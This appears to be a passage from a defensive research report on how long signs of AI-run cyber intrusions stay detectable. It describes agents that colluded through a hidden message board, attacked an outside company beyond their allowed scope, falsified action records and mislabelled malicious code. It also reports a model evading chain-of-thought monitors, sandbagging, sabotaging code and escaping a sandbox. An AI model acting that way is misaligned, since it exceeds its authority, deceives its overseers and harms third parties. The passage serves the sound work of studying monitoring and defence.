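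This scenario is less worrying for catching attacks, because the reviewer thought a model trained this way would probably still reveal a damaging action in its reasoning when it took one. Redwood also thinks accidental grading may matter less than spillover. In the earlier post, one of its researchers guessed that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because Anthropic's don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering.

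### Who could do this to an attacking agent

An operator who only sends instructions to a model can't apply this kind of pressure. They can ask it to word its reasoning differently, and GPT-6 Astra does this much better than earlier OpenAI models, but asking doesn't change the model itself.

An operator with an open-weight model can train it further. This doesn't take a large company, since Yan and Hewitt trained on a rented service in runs of 120 to 800 steps. But an operator who runs a model privately has little to gain by making its reasoning less revealing, because nobody else reads it. Victims see the comments left in finished code, and deleting those is much easier than retraining a model.

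Criminals might also train a model simply to make it better at breaking into systems. If they told it openly what they wanted, its instructions would match what it was rewarded for, and its reasoning would probably stay candid. The result is harder to predict if the instructions contain a cover story.

The developer has much more influence, since a change in training reaches all of a model's users. In the dating-app case, Claude's reasoning sometimes identified harm that the operator's instructions had left out. A grader that marked down any unpleasant reasoning could discourage the model from writing about such harm, which would help every attacker who used the model without their having to do anything. However, OpenAI's experiment penalised statements about the model's own cheating, so it is only indirect evidence about what a model would write about its operator.

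Outsiders would have trouble discovering such a change. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write that outsiders often can't verify how much pressure a company's training puts on the chain of thought, and that companies are unlikely to disclose it because training details are commercially sensitive. They recommend that companies instead report measurable results, including how much reading the reasoning improves a monitor's performance, and give qualified outsiders access to the raw text.

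The effects could also spread to other models. OpenAI trains some models partly on the outputs of earlier ones, and Redwood warns that a later model may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. The same could happen when another company distils a model's reasoning into its own model. If that company released its model for download, operators could end up running an agent with less revealing reasoning on their own machines, even though neither they nor the company intended this.

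## The Hugging Face incident and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of their chains of thought, which is consistent with the lesson of its penalty experiment. In July 2026, some of its agents broke into another company's systems, and their reasoning was full of remarks about what they were doing and whether it was allowed. In September, OpenAI released a model that writes down less of its reasoning and has much more control over what it writes.

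### How the agents got out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have no solution.

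The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they all downloaded software packages from the same internal server, and on 8 July one of them discovered that it could leave messages there in folder names. Others found the messages and replied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a Redwood researcher worked with its staff on the investigation.

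About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and their instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended flaw. They had already worked out how to calculate the hidden codes, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any code obtained another way. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the codes they had would have been enough.

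On 10 July, an agent found valid Hugging Face access keys left exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The company cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when a security alert flagged unusual use of credentials on its own network. The alert was based on the agents' actions, since nobody was monitoring their reasoning.

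### What the reasoning showed

Agents often wrote that the attack was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another wrote, "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 already active on the message board quickly joined in. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found at most six, none of which went through with it.

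The agents also planned deception openly. They developed ways to make the record show one command while a different one ran, to fool a scorer they imagined. METR found altered entries in about 7% of its transcripts, all of them apparently small tests. The agents showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR suggests that the agents' training may have left them unconcerned about scorers reading their reasoning. In a few places, the reasoning was therefore a more reliable guide to what an agent had done than the record of its actions.

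Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning, and some of the text it did see was false. One agent submitted a malicious change to the company's code and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. Anyone at Hugging Face who relied on the label would have thought the change was routine maintenance. OpenAI, however, had a record of how the agent came to make it.

The agents' exact motives for attacking were hard to determine, even with their reasoning available. METR had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR concluded that understanding the scorer was the main motive, while OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

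### How readable it was

The agents wrote in very condensed English. For example, "Need respect JAN hold" meant that the agent should obey another agent's request to wait. METR found excerpts like this difficult to interpret without a lot of context, and it marked some passages in its paraphrases as guesses and others as unknown.

The amount of text was a bigger obstacle. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. This used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The AI readers made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a long time to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described the mislabelled change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and the label deceptive.

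A monitor at an AI company has the same problem. It has to read more text than people can check, and if it tends to accept an agent's excuses, candid reasoning won't help much.

### Would a monitor have caught them?

OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. It says the monitoring system it had by late August "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Davies and Bearman report the claim more cautiously, saying the system would "likely" have caught it.

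The caution is sensible because OpenAI's claim is about a system deployed after the incident, and OpenAI had used hindsight to help the monitor in its retrospective review recognise this kind of behaviour. OpenAI doesn't say whether the deployed system included those improvements, or how many false alarms it raises. METR's investigation didn't cover the question. Still, the claim is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about attacking outside systems.

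An alert would also have helped only if someone acted on it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the package server. The people who dealt with the crash didn't understand what the message board meant, and restarted the tests after rebuilding the server. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an agent's work after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

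### Measuring what a monitor gains from the reasoning

An incident like this can't show how often a monitor would succeed. For that, OpenAI uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues developed, introduced in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers know the correct answer. The questions are of three types:

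- **Intervention.** The researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether it influenced the model's answer.
- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- **Outcome.** The monitor has to say whether the result has some property, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

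The researchers then vary what the monitor can see. An action-only monitor gets the task, the tool calls, their results and the final answer. A CoT-only monitor gets the task and the chain of thought. A full-context monitor gets everything.

OpenAI summarises the results with its monitorability score, the product of the shares of bad and harmless cases that the monitor gets right. Flagging everything would score 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing a coin 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose that a monitor wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases whatever it sees, but catches 60% of bad ones from actions alone and 90% from the full context. Its score rises from 0.54 to 0.81, so reading the reasoning is worth 0.27. (These figures are invented.)

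In the original study, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

These tests mostly measure what a model reveals when it has no particular reason to hide anything. Controllability, a model's ability to control its chain of thought, matters when it does have a reason. Testing every motive a model might have for hiding its reasoning would be very difficult, so in early 2026 OpenAI instead measured how well models follow instructions about their chain of thought. Each task combines an ordinary problem with a rule for the chain of thought, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words relevant to the problem. Larger models followed these rules better, but models followed them less well when they reasoned for longer and after additional training. OpenAI concluded that controllability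 was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

### GPT-6 Astra in ordinary use

That conclusion was out of date within months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model's safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

In the tests where nobody encouraged Astra to evade the monitor, its reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. This was mainly because Astra more often produced a very short or empty chain of thought, which left the monitor little or nothing to read. When Astra reasoned at length, most of the difference disappeared.

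Some of it remained, however. In a test on health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion. In a test with impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe its cheating as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more often wrote that it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor can miss a euphemism even if the model didn't intend one.

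Astra's actions, in contrast, were easier to monitor than Sol's. This was partly a real improvement, because its final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, and partly the result of clumsiness. In a test that involved leaking confidential figures, both models succeeded, but Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol hid them more subtly. Monitors that saw both the actions and the reasoning still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

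Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra mathematics problems and allowed no written reasoning. Astra's time horizon, usually defined as how long people need for problems that a model solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if its training data included some of the problems. OpenAI separately found a large increase in what Astra could do without a chain of thought. The company has no plans to offer customers a mode with the reasoning switched off.

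The institute could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. There were early signs that the reasoning became less legible late in long tasks. The institute also found that up to 80% of the OpenAI summaries that outsiders have to rely on were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

Astra could still be very candid in a situation like the one in July. The institute simulated difficult security tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning always considered which targets it was allowed to attack, but it often attacked others anyway. It attacked targets that weren't allowed in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. Astra also often wrote that the situation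 might be a simulation, so it is unclear how it would behave in a real one.

### How well Astra controls its reasoning

The change in controllability was even larger. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule about its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In the institute's own test, the figures were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. As with earlier models, Astra's control weakened as its reasoning got longer.

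In one example, each model had to answer a history question without thinking about it. GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the strange instruction and then the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by a window, and then gave the correct answer. Astra presumably knew the answer already, so the example shows only that it can write about something else when it doesn't need to reason.

OpenAI hasn't found the cause. Further training had reduced controllability in earlier models, but Astra's increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. It found that controllability rose along with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. This may be because a model that needs its chain of thought less can control what it writes there more freely, but the correlation doesn't establish that.

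### When Astra had instructions to evade

Following a rule about capital letters is different from hiding an attack, so OpenAI also told Astra to do harmful things and measured how often monitors detected them. OpenAI removed the harmful instructions from the monitors' input. The table gives some of the results.

| What Astra did on instruction | What the prompt said about monitoring | Caught by a CoT-only monitor | Caught by a full-context monitor |
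|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy server | Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked a decoy server | That a monitor would read its reasoning | Far less than 100% | 100% |
| Gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge | To avoid detection | Under 11% | Close to 0% |
| Did programming tasks badly | To avoid detection | 0% | 2.1% |
| Solved a hard maths problem in secret during a programming job | To avoid detection | Not reported separately | 100% |

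The second row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on reasoning alone. Nobody told Astra to hide the attack, but a sentence saying that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write much less, and some of the successful attacks contained no chain of thought. However, a monitor that could see the commands Astra used caught every attack.

The failures with wrong answers and bad programming have a different explanation. A deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake, so the actions contain little evidence. The full-context monitor was also the first layer of OpenAI's general system and wasn't designed for this test. The monitor missed nearly all of Astra's wrong answers, even when Astra had no instruction to hide them, and nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose. This matters a lot for safety testing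 but less for intrusions, because an attacker has to do something to a victim's machine.

Sabotage inside OpenAI's own code resembled an intrusion more closely. Astra often got past monitors that read only its reasoning, especially when it had step-by-step guidance and reasoned briefly. It hardly ever got past a monitor that saw everything and was set to flag anything doubtful. In one case where it got past that monitor, Astra redirected requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and described this as a limited, permitted test alongside its real work. OpenAI's everyday system sometimes detected the sabotage but didn't rate it urgent enough to call the security team.

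In another test, Astra's secret task was to escape from a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. It evaded monitors that read only its chain of thought less often when it reasoned for longer, apparently because it had more opportunities to accidentally reveal the task.

Hiding the instructions from the monitors makes sense if the worry is that a model will develop a harmful aim by itself. A criminal operator, however, has to send instructions through the provider, so a request that Astra keep an attack out of its reasoning goes into the provider's records. A short notice about monitoring would look much more innocent, and it had a large effect in the decoy test. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors both actions and reasoning in all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

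The measurements may also become less reliable. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable in a test with impossible programming tasks, monitors caught less of its cheating. Asking it to be more monitorable did not help them catch more. A deceptive model could in principle lower its score this way, or reveal more in tests than in use.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon

Other companies have reported similar trends but given outsiders less detail to compare. Davies and Bearman write that Anthropic has raised concerns like OpenAI's, particularly about its most powerful Mythos-class models, and cite the system cards for Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", although it called the model's reasoning "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

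These statements can't support a ranking of the companies, because a company that published more bad results could have been more open. Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026 on the five indicators they want companies to report, such as legibility and how much harmful behaviour gets past a monitor. Each indicator appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company covered all five, and most of the tests were private.

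Openness didn't stop the decline either. OpenAI released Astra despite its results, arguing that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. It also warned that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident in its monitoring.

### Does a hard task force a model to reveal itself?

The main reason to expect written reasoning to stay useful is the argument by Korbak and colleagues that a model needs it for hard tasks. It runs roughly as follows:

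1. Some harmful tasks need more consecutive steps than a transformer can take without writing anything down.
2. A model doing such a task must therefore write down intermediate results and read them back.
3. A monitor can understand what the model writes.
4. What the model writes reveals that the task is harmful.

If all these steps hold, a model can't complete those tasks without giving a monitor the chance to stop it. Astra's results support some steps better than others.

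The limit on unwritten steps still exists, but it seems much higher for Astra than for Sol, and design changes could raise it further. Davies and Bearman mention media reports that Astra uses a "looped transformer", which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Such a model sends its internal results through some of its layers several times, so it can do more work before producing the next piece of text. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater controllability, but controllability is separate from how much the model can do without writing.

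As the limit rises, fewer harmful tasks exceed it. An operator can also keep each task below it by dividing up the work, as GTG-1002 did for other reasons. An agent can also keep intermediate results outside its chain of thought by running a command, reading the output and choosing the next command without writing any reasoning in between. This is probably how Astra attacked the decoy server with an empty chain of thought. Such an attack still leaves a long, detailed record, but of actions rather than reasoning.

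The secret maths problems are the best evidence that a model must write down what it can't do internally. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to hide the answer in its code. Astra solved them, but the full-context monitor noticed every time. So far, OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. However, this was an easy case for the monitor because it was looking specifically for mathematics, which stands out in a programming job.

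Compressed writing hasn't yet made the reasoning unreadable. The institute could follow most of Astra's reasoning, and METR could follow much of what the agents wrote in July. But both had trouble with some passages, so this part of the argument depends on models' writing not drifting much further from ordinary English.

The last step is the weakest, because reasoning can be necessary and readable without revealing what a monitor is looking for. Bürger and colleagues found this with medical diagnoses. An intruding agent that is mapping a network needs to write down which machines it has found and which passwords work on them, but it would write much the same notes during an authorised security test.

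The agents in July revealed more than that because they knew what their task allowed and had to persuade themselves to go beyond it. A criminal's agent may not need to do this if its operator has told it that the whole network is a permitted target. It can then reason at length about how to get in without considering whether it should.

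## What decided how long each signal lasted

In the cases so far, signals lasted from a week to many years. The table compares all eight cases. "No measurement" means nobody has published a usable figure.

| Signal | Who produced it | Cost of removing it | How soon the other side got feedback | Did defenders publish it? | Observed time to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of spam | Spammers and their software | Almost nothing for wording, more for links and sending addresses | At once, by testing a draft | Yes | Under a week for some techniques at Hotmail; about three years for 48% of SpamAssassin's tests |
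| Conficker's domain names | The worm's author | A rewrite of much of the worm | Probably within days, because anyone could see which names were taken | Yes | About four weeks after defenders agreed to block the names |
| "Delve" in scientific papers | Language models, with authors' approval | Seconds | No measurement | Yes | Weeks until the first fall; about a year to lose half its share in journals |
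| JADEPUFFER's narration | The agent | Almost nothing once the code was finished | No measurement | Yes | No measurement, because new tools could explain the change |
| Comments and notes in other AI-run intrusions | Agents and their operators | Almost nothing for comments, more for notes that agents share | No measurement | Yes | No measurement |
| Requests and reasoning that providers hold | Operators and models | New accounts, or a move to an open-weight model | At once for a refusal, days or weeks for a ban | Mostly not | No measurement |
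| Admissions of cheating in OpenAI's experiment | The model in training | Almost nothing, because the cheating took little reasoning | With every scored attempt | Not applicable | Within one training run |
| Readable reasoning, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | The model | Little on easy tasks, a lot on hard ones | Not applicable, since no attacker caused the change | Yes | One new model |

No row about real AI-run attacks has a time to decline, so any forecast for them has to borrow from the older cases.

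Those cases show that how long a signal lasts depends on more than how hard it is to remove. Conficker's author did a lot of work to escape domain blocking in about four weeks, while many spammers kept features for years that they could have changed with no effort. Conficker's author stood to lose control of millions of machines, whereas a spammer lost almost nothing when a message failed to reach one inbox.

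Espionage groups also varied widely in how they reacted to public reports about them. *Hide and Seek* collects examples from Dennesen and Siedlarz's work as analysts at the security company FireEye. The group behind the Careto spying tool shut down its operation about four hours after a blog post about it. APT3 rewrote its phishing emails and altered its malware within a day. FIN4, which stole information useful for trading shares, appeared to stop after a report in December 2014. But APT28, which gathered intelligence for the Russian government, carried on through more than 20 reports in a year.

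In one example, a group called APT17 hid the address of its control server between two marker phrases in text on a Microsoft website. FireEye and Microsoft exposed the trick in May 2015, and by August the group was using different phrases. This was a lot like deleting a comment, because the group kept its method and changed only the words that defenders had learned to look for.

Dennesen and Siedlarz chose these cases to illustrate a talk, so the cases can't show what a typical group does. Both authors also caution that they could report only what FireEye saw. A group that seems to have stopped may have changed enough to escape notice.

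### When removing a trace pays

An operator gains by removing a trace if

*c* < *p* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of removing it, including any loss in the agent's performance, *p* is the added chance that the trace gets the attack stopped, and *L* is what the operator loses if that happens. This is the trade-off in Dalvi and colleagues' spam model, with the chance of being stopped made explicit.

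Suppose the comments in an agent's code add 2 percentage points to the chance of being stopped, and a stopped attack loses the operator $5,000. Removing the comments saves 0.02 × $5,000 = $100 on average. If removal costs $20 in time and testing, the operator comes out $80 ahead. Now suppose the trace is a set of working notes that several agents share, and that deleting it would lose the operator $400 through repeated work and missed openings. With the same added risk and the same loss from a stopped attack, deleting the notes would save only $100, so the operator is better off keeping them. Deleting them would pay only if they added more than 8 percentage points to the chance of being stopped.

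(These figures are invented, and an operator could also move the notes to another machine, which might cost far less than doing without them.)

*p* is roughly the product of three chances: that someone notices the trace, that they act on it in time, and that nothing else would have stopped the attack. If those are 40%, 25% and 20%, *p* is 2%. If defenders notice every comment but always too late to act, the second chance is zero, and so is *p*. The operator then has no reason to spend any money on removing comments.

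This may be why attackers have left so much text behind. JADEPUFFER's operator reused an email address that Sysdig had published, with no obvious consequence. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents wrote openly about going out of bounds while nobody was monitoring their reasoning.

Defenders are often late with more conventional signals too. In *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) searched almost a year of traffic records from several government networks for internet addresses, domain names and file hashes that two leading security companies had linked to attacks. The search covered the 50 days before and after each item's publication and found about 248,000 items. Of these, 81% were last seen before publication, so a customer who blocked them on the day they were published would have stopped nothing.

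Publication may still have had some effect, since the chance of seeing a given item on a given day was 3.2 percentage points lower afterwards. But sightings had peaked about 30 days before publication and were already falling, so Bouwman and colleagues don't claim that publication caused the drop. They also couldn't check whether each sighting was really an attack.

Another explanation they offer for the early departures is that attackers expect exposure and move on before it comes. In an earlier spam study that they cite, senders used 66% of abusive addresses for only one day. If this explanation is right, the rule depends on the operator's own estimate of *p*, so a signal that nobody acts on creates pressure only if operators believe that somebody will act on it.

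There may be a fairly low chance that an AI-run intrusion could be stopped only by reading the agent's narration. *Defaulting on tech debt* (Graslie, 2026) reviewed eight publicly documented operations that used AI and found no new attack techniques. Where the entry method was known, it was conventional. Existing security tools can therefore catch many of these attacks without the narration, and in those cases removing it wouldn't help the operator.

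Using several signals together has a similar effect. Irwin and Friedman found that the average spam message matched almost nine SpamAssassin tests, so a sender who fixed one might gain nothing. Likewise, deleting comments does little to hide an agent that also works at an inhuman speed and copies a whole database, although an operator who knows about all three signs might hide them all.

The rule also assumes that the operator knows about the trace and bothers to weigh it up, which many won't. Others will pay once and benefit repeatedly, because an instruction to leave out comments can stay in an agent's settings. If the $20 is spread over 50 attacks, it comes to 40 cents per attack. Some losses also occur long after an attack has succeeded, such as when an old note helps investigators identify its author. An operator who fears arrest should include that in *L*, even if the victim could never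 have read the note in time.

### A simple model of decline

Suppose that a fixed share *r* of the operators who still leave a trace stop doing so each month. After *t* months, the share remaining is (1 − *r*)^*t*, and half are left after

ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *r*)

months. That is 6.6 months if 10% stop each month and 1.9 months if 30% do.

Some operators never adapt, like the senders of old-fashioned spam. If they make up a share *f* of the total, the remaining share is

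*S*(*t*) = *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)^*t*

The table uses a floor of 20%, roughly the share of "classical" spam in 2010.

| Months | 10% stop each month, no floor | 10%, with floor | 30% stop each month, no floor | 30%, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 78% | 34% | 47% |
| 6 | 53% | 63% | 12% | 29% |
| 12 | 28% | 43% | 1% | 21% |
| 24 | 8% | 26% | 0.02% | 20% |

The floor makes little difference in the first few months but a great deal later. A defender who drops a signal because it catches only a quarter of what it once did may be giving up detections that would have lasted. In a small example of this risk from spam filtering, Guerra and colleagues noticed that the kind of spam SpamAssassin's 2007 release recognised best had become more common again in 2010. They suggested that spammers were returning to an old tactic because the newest release was worse at detecting it.

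Newcomers can hold a signal up too. Suppose that each month a share *e* of operators leave and new ones replace them, and that the new ones all start with an agent's default habits. The share leaving the trace then settles at

*e* / (1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*))

If 10% of operators are new each month and 10% of the rest stop leaving a readable reasoning trace, the share who leave one settles at 53%. If 30% stop, it settles at 27%. Readable traces could therefore stay common for as long as AI keeps drawing in inexperienced attackers, even if each of them eventually learns to turn the trace off.

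Of the older cases, "delve" gives the most usable rate. The share of MDPI articles containing the word fell from 4.9% in 2024 to 2.1% in 2025, a decline of about 7% a month. That rate reflects both authors' choices and changes in the models, but it is still a better starting point than the SpamAssassin figures, which count the rules that stopped matching spam, not the senders who changed their habits.

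### One default, many attackers

The model's curve is smooth because the operators in it decide separately. Spammers mostly did, since they used many different mailing programs and wrote their own messages. Attackers who use AI agents share a few models and harnesses, so one company can change the traces that many of them leave.

Suppose that 60% of attackers use one model, which puts comments in 80% of its scripts, and the rest use models that put comments in 50%. Overall, 68% of malicious scripts have comments. If an update to the first model cuts its share to 10%, the overall share falls to 26% as soon as its users switch to the new version. This happens without any attacker deciding to remove comments, and another update could bring them back just as fast. On the decay curve with a 10% monthly rate and no floor, the same fall would take about nine months.

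Other signals have already weakened in a similar way. Detectors trained on Meta's earlier models missed Muse-Glimmer's text, and Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Anthropic has also changed the instructions about comments in Claude Code, which most of the banned accounts it studied had used.

Such changes affect the most capable attackers less. Anthropic found that the scaffolding, or harness, that higher-risk attackers built around the model was the most durable difference between them and other attackers. People who write their own harness can also give the model their own instructions about comments and notes.

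So far, attackers seem to share mainstream tools more than criminal ones. In the first half of 2026, ZeroFox reported rapid growth in malicious chatbots and stolen AI accounts but found no ready-made kits on sale for agent-run attacks. If such kits appear, the rule for removing traces will favour removal much more strongly, because a seller could strip out comments once for all customers, including those unaware of the problem. The Mutation Engine similarly let other virus writers disguise their code.

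### How long each kind of trace may last

The estimates below are judgements. Each is the time from December 2026 until the signal catches half the share of AI-run intrusions it catches now. The ranges are meant to contain the right answer about four times in five.

| Trace | Central estimate | Range | Most likely cause of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in payloads | 14 months | 4 months to 3 years | Operators' instructions, or a new default |
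| Agents' working files on victims' machines | 18 months | 6 months to 4 years | Operators keeping the files elsewhere |
| Reasoning that a provider reads together with requests and commands | 3 years | 1 to 7 years | A move to open-weight models |
| Raw chain of thought read by itself | 1 year | The next major model to 4 years | Changes in how developers build and train models |

The figure for comments comes from the decay model, using the 7% monthly rate for "delve" and a floor of 20%. A monthly rate of 20% would give about four months, and 3% would give nearly three years. Criminals have more at stake than scientists and can automate the removal, which is a reason to expect a faster decline. But Unit 42 found descriptive comments in every campaign it reviewed from July to September, so few operators seem to have started removing them. Remarks that state a purpose could disappear sooner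 than ordinary comments, because operators can get rid of them with a cover story instead of deleting them.

Agents will probably keep writing working files for much longer than 18 months, because long attacks depend on them. But victims may stop finding these files, because an operator can store them on another machine. Nobody has published how often victims find such files today, so the range is wide.

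A provider's view should last longest, since operators can't edit it and it includes the agent's commands. Seeing the commands kept monitoring reliable in OpenAI's decoy test. A half-life of three years means that providers lose sight of about 2% of the remaining attackers each month, mainly because those attackers switch to models that no provider watches. That estimate could be too optimistic if open-weight models catch up quickly.

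In the same test, the chain of thought was much weaker evidence without the commands. Another rise in controllability as large as the one from Sol to Astra could plausibly halve what a monitor catches from reasoning alone. But the training methods of Yan and Hewitt and of Anwar and colleagues suggest that developers can also reverse the trend, in which case the signal might not decline at all.

### Publishing a signal or keeping it private

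Publishing a signal lets more defenders use it and gives attackers a reason to avoid it. In June 2014, the security company Arbor Networks described in detail a tool used by APT12, an espionage group with suspected links to the Chinese military. Eleven weeks later, the group attacked a Taiwanese ministry with an altered version that got past the existing detection rules, according to FireEye's post *Darwin's Favorite APT Group*, reprinted in Australian Security Magazine. FireEye saw only a brief pause in the group's activity and thought the new version was a stopgap while the group built something better.

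According to a talk abstract from LABScon, a security conference, disclosure can leave defenders unable to discover new activity, and attackers now react faster than they used to. The abstract gives no figures for either claim.

Whether publishing a signal is worthwhile depends a lot on who holds it. If a signal decays at a steady rate, the number of attacks it catches over its life is proportional to the share it catches at first times its half-life. For example, publication might cut the half-life from 24 months to 6 but let defenders who see 40% of all attacks use the signal.

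| Who discovered the signal | If they keep it private | If they publish it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security company that sees 5% of attacks | 5 × 24 = 120 | 40 × 6 = 240 | Publish |
| A model provider that sees 30% of attacks | 30 × 24 = 720 | 40 × 6 = 240 | Keep private |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difference between security companies and model providers. A security company's customers are a small share of possible victims, and any victim could look for a comment in a payload. A provider already sees all the traffic to its own models, and victims can't look for signals in the reasoning because they never receive it. Anthropic therefore had good reason to be vague about how it detected GTG-1002.

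It is largely too late to keep the signal in comments secret. Clark, Morin and Trent have all recommended looking for narration, and on 12 August Graslie again called it a telltale sign that people rarely leave. Defenders can still withhold details, such as which phrases trigger an alert or how much narration it takes.

Defenders have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can share a signal within a closed group, although the people fighting the Conficker worm worried that its author was reading their mailing list. They can also publish how common a signal is without publishing the rule that finds it. If security companies reported every quarter what share of captured attacks contained comments, stated purposes or working notes, they would fill several empty cells in the comparison of the eight cases and tell attackers little they don't already know.

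Dennesen and Siedlarz suggest questions to ask before exposing a group, including how adaptable it is, how badly it wants a particular target and whether exposure will make it harder to detect later. They think exposure is most likely to disrupt groups with few tools and little ability to adapt. JADEPUFFER's operator may have looked like such a group in June, but returned within about two weeks with a much better program.

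### Blocking, sorting and investigating afterwards

Defenders also reveal a signal by the way they use it. If a security tool blocks a script because of a comment, the agent gets an error within seconds and can try again without the comment. Agents like JADEPUFFER's correct such errors quickly, so a rule that blocks scripts for their comments might work for only a few attempts.

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook slowed attackers' learning. It divides each contest into a period before the defence takes effect, when the attacker has the advantage, and a period when the defence works and the attacker has yet to notice or get around it. Facebook tried to shorten the first period and lengthen the second. One method was to hide its response. Someone using a suspected phishing account could still see the messages they sent, but the intended victims couldn't.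 Another was to favour features that were hard for attackers to change, such as internet addresses, over text patterns, even if the text patterns were more accurate at the time.

Using comments to sort alerts reveals much less to the operator than using them to block scripts. An analyst might look first at a suspicious script that also contains narration, then cut off the attack because of what the script does. The operator learns that the attack failed, but not that the comments played a part. Sorting also tolerates false alarms that would make blocking impossible, because a harmless script flagged by mistake only moves up a queue.

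The drawback is that an analyst may not respond in time. JADEPUFFER's agent destroyed a database about half an hour after it began the extortion stage, and alerts can easily wait longer than that in an analyst's queue. Stein and colleagues argued that a quick, rough response often beats a careful one, because attacks spread and change while defenders refine their methods. Detection rules may also be most useful when they are new. Bouwman and colleagues cite a finding by Vermeer and others that rules at one security-monitoring company produced most of their alerts in the first week after they were written.

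Defenders can get both speed and secrecy by using separate signals for blocking and for investigation. They can base automatic blocking on actions that an attack needs but the application has no legitimate reason to take, such as Clark's example of Langflow creating containers. An operator who learns about such a rule still has to find another way to carry out the attack. Narration can then help analysts choose which alerts to read and work out what the attacker wanted.

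Investigating after an attack gives the operator the least reason to remove a signal, because the operator may never find out that anyone read the text. It can't save the first victim, but it can reveal which passwords the agent took, whether a claimed backup exists and which other companies it planned to attack. Bouwman and colleagues conclude that searching stored records is now a better use of commercial threat data than blocking in real time.

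That only works if the records still exist. In their data, half of the items last appeared 27 days or more before publication, so a company that deleted its traffic records after four weeks would have lost the evidence for many of them. Payloads take up more space than traffic records and may contain passwords or customers' data, so companies have reason to delete them even sooner.
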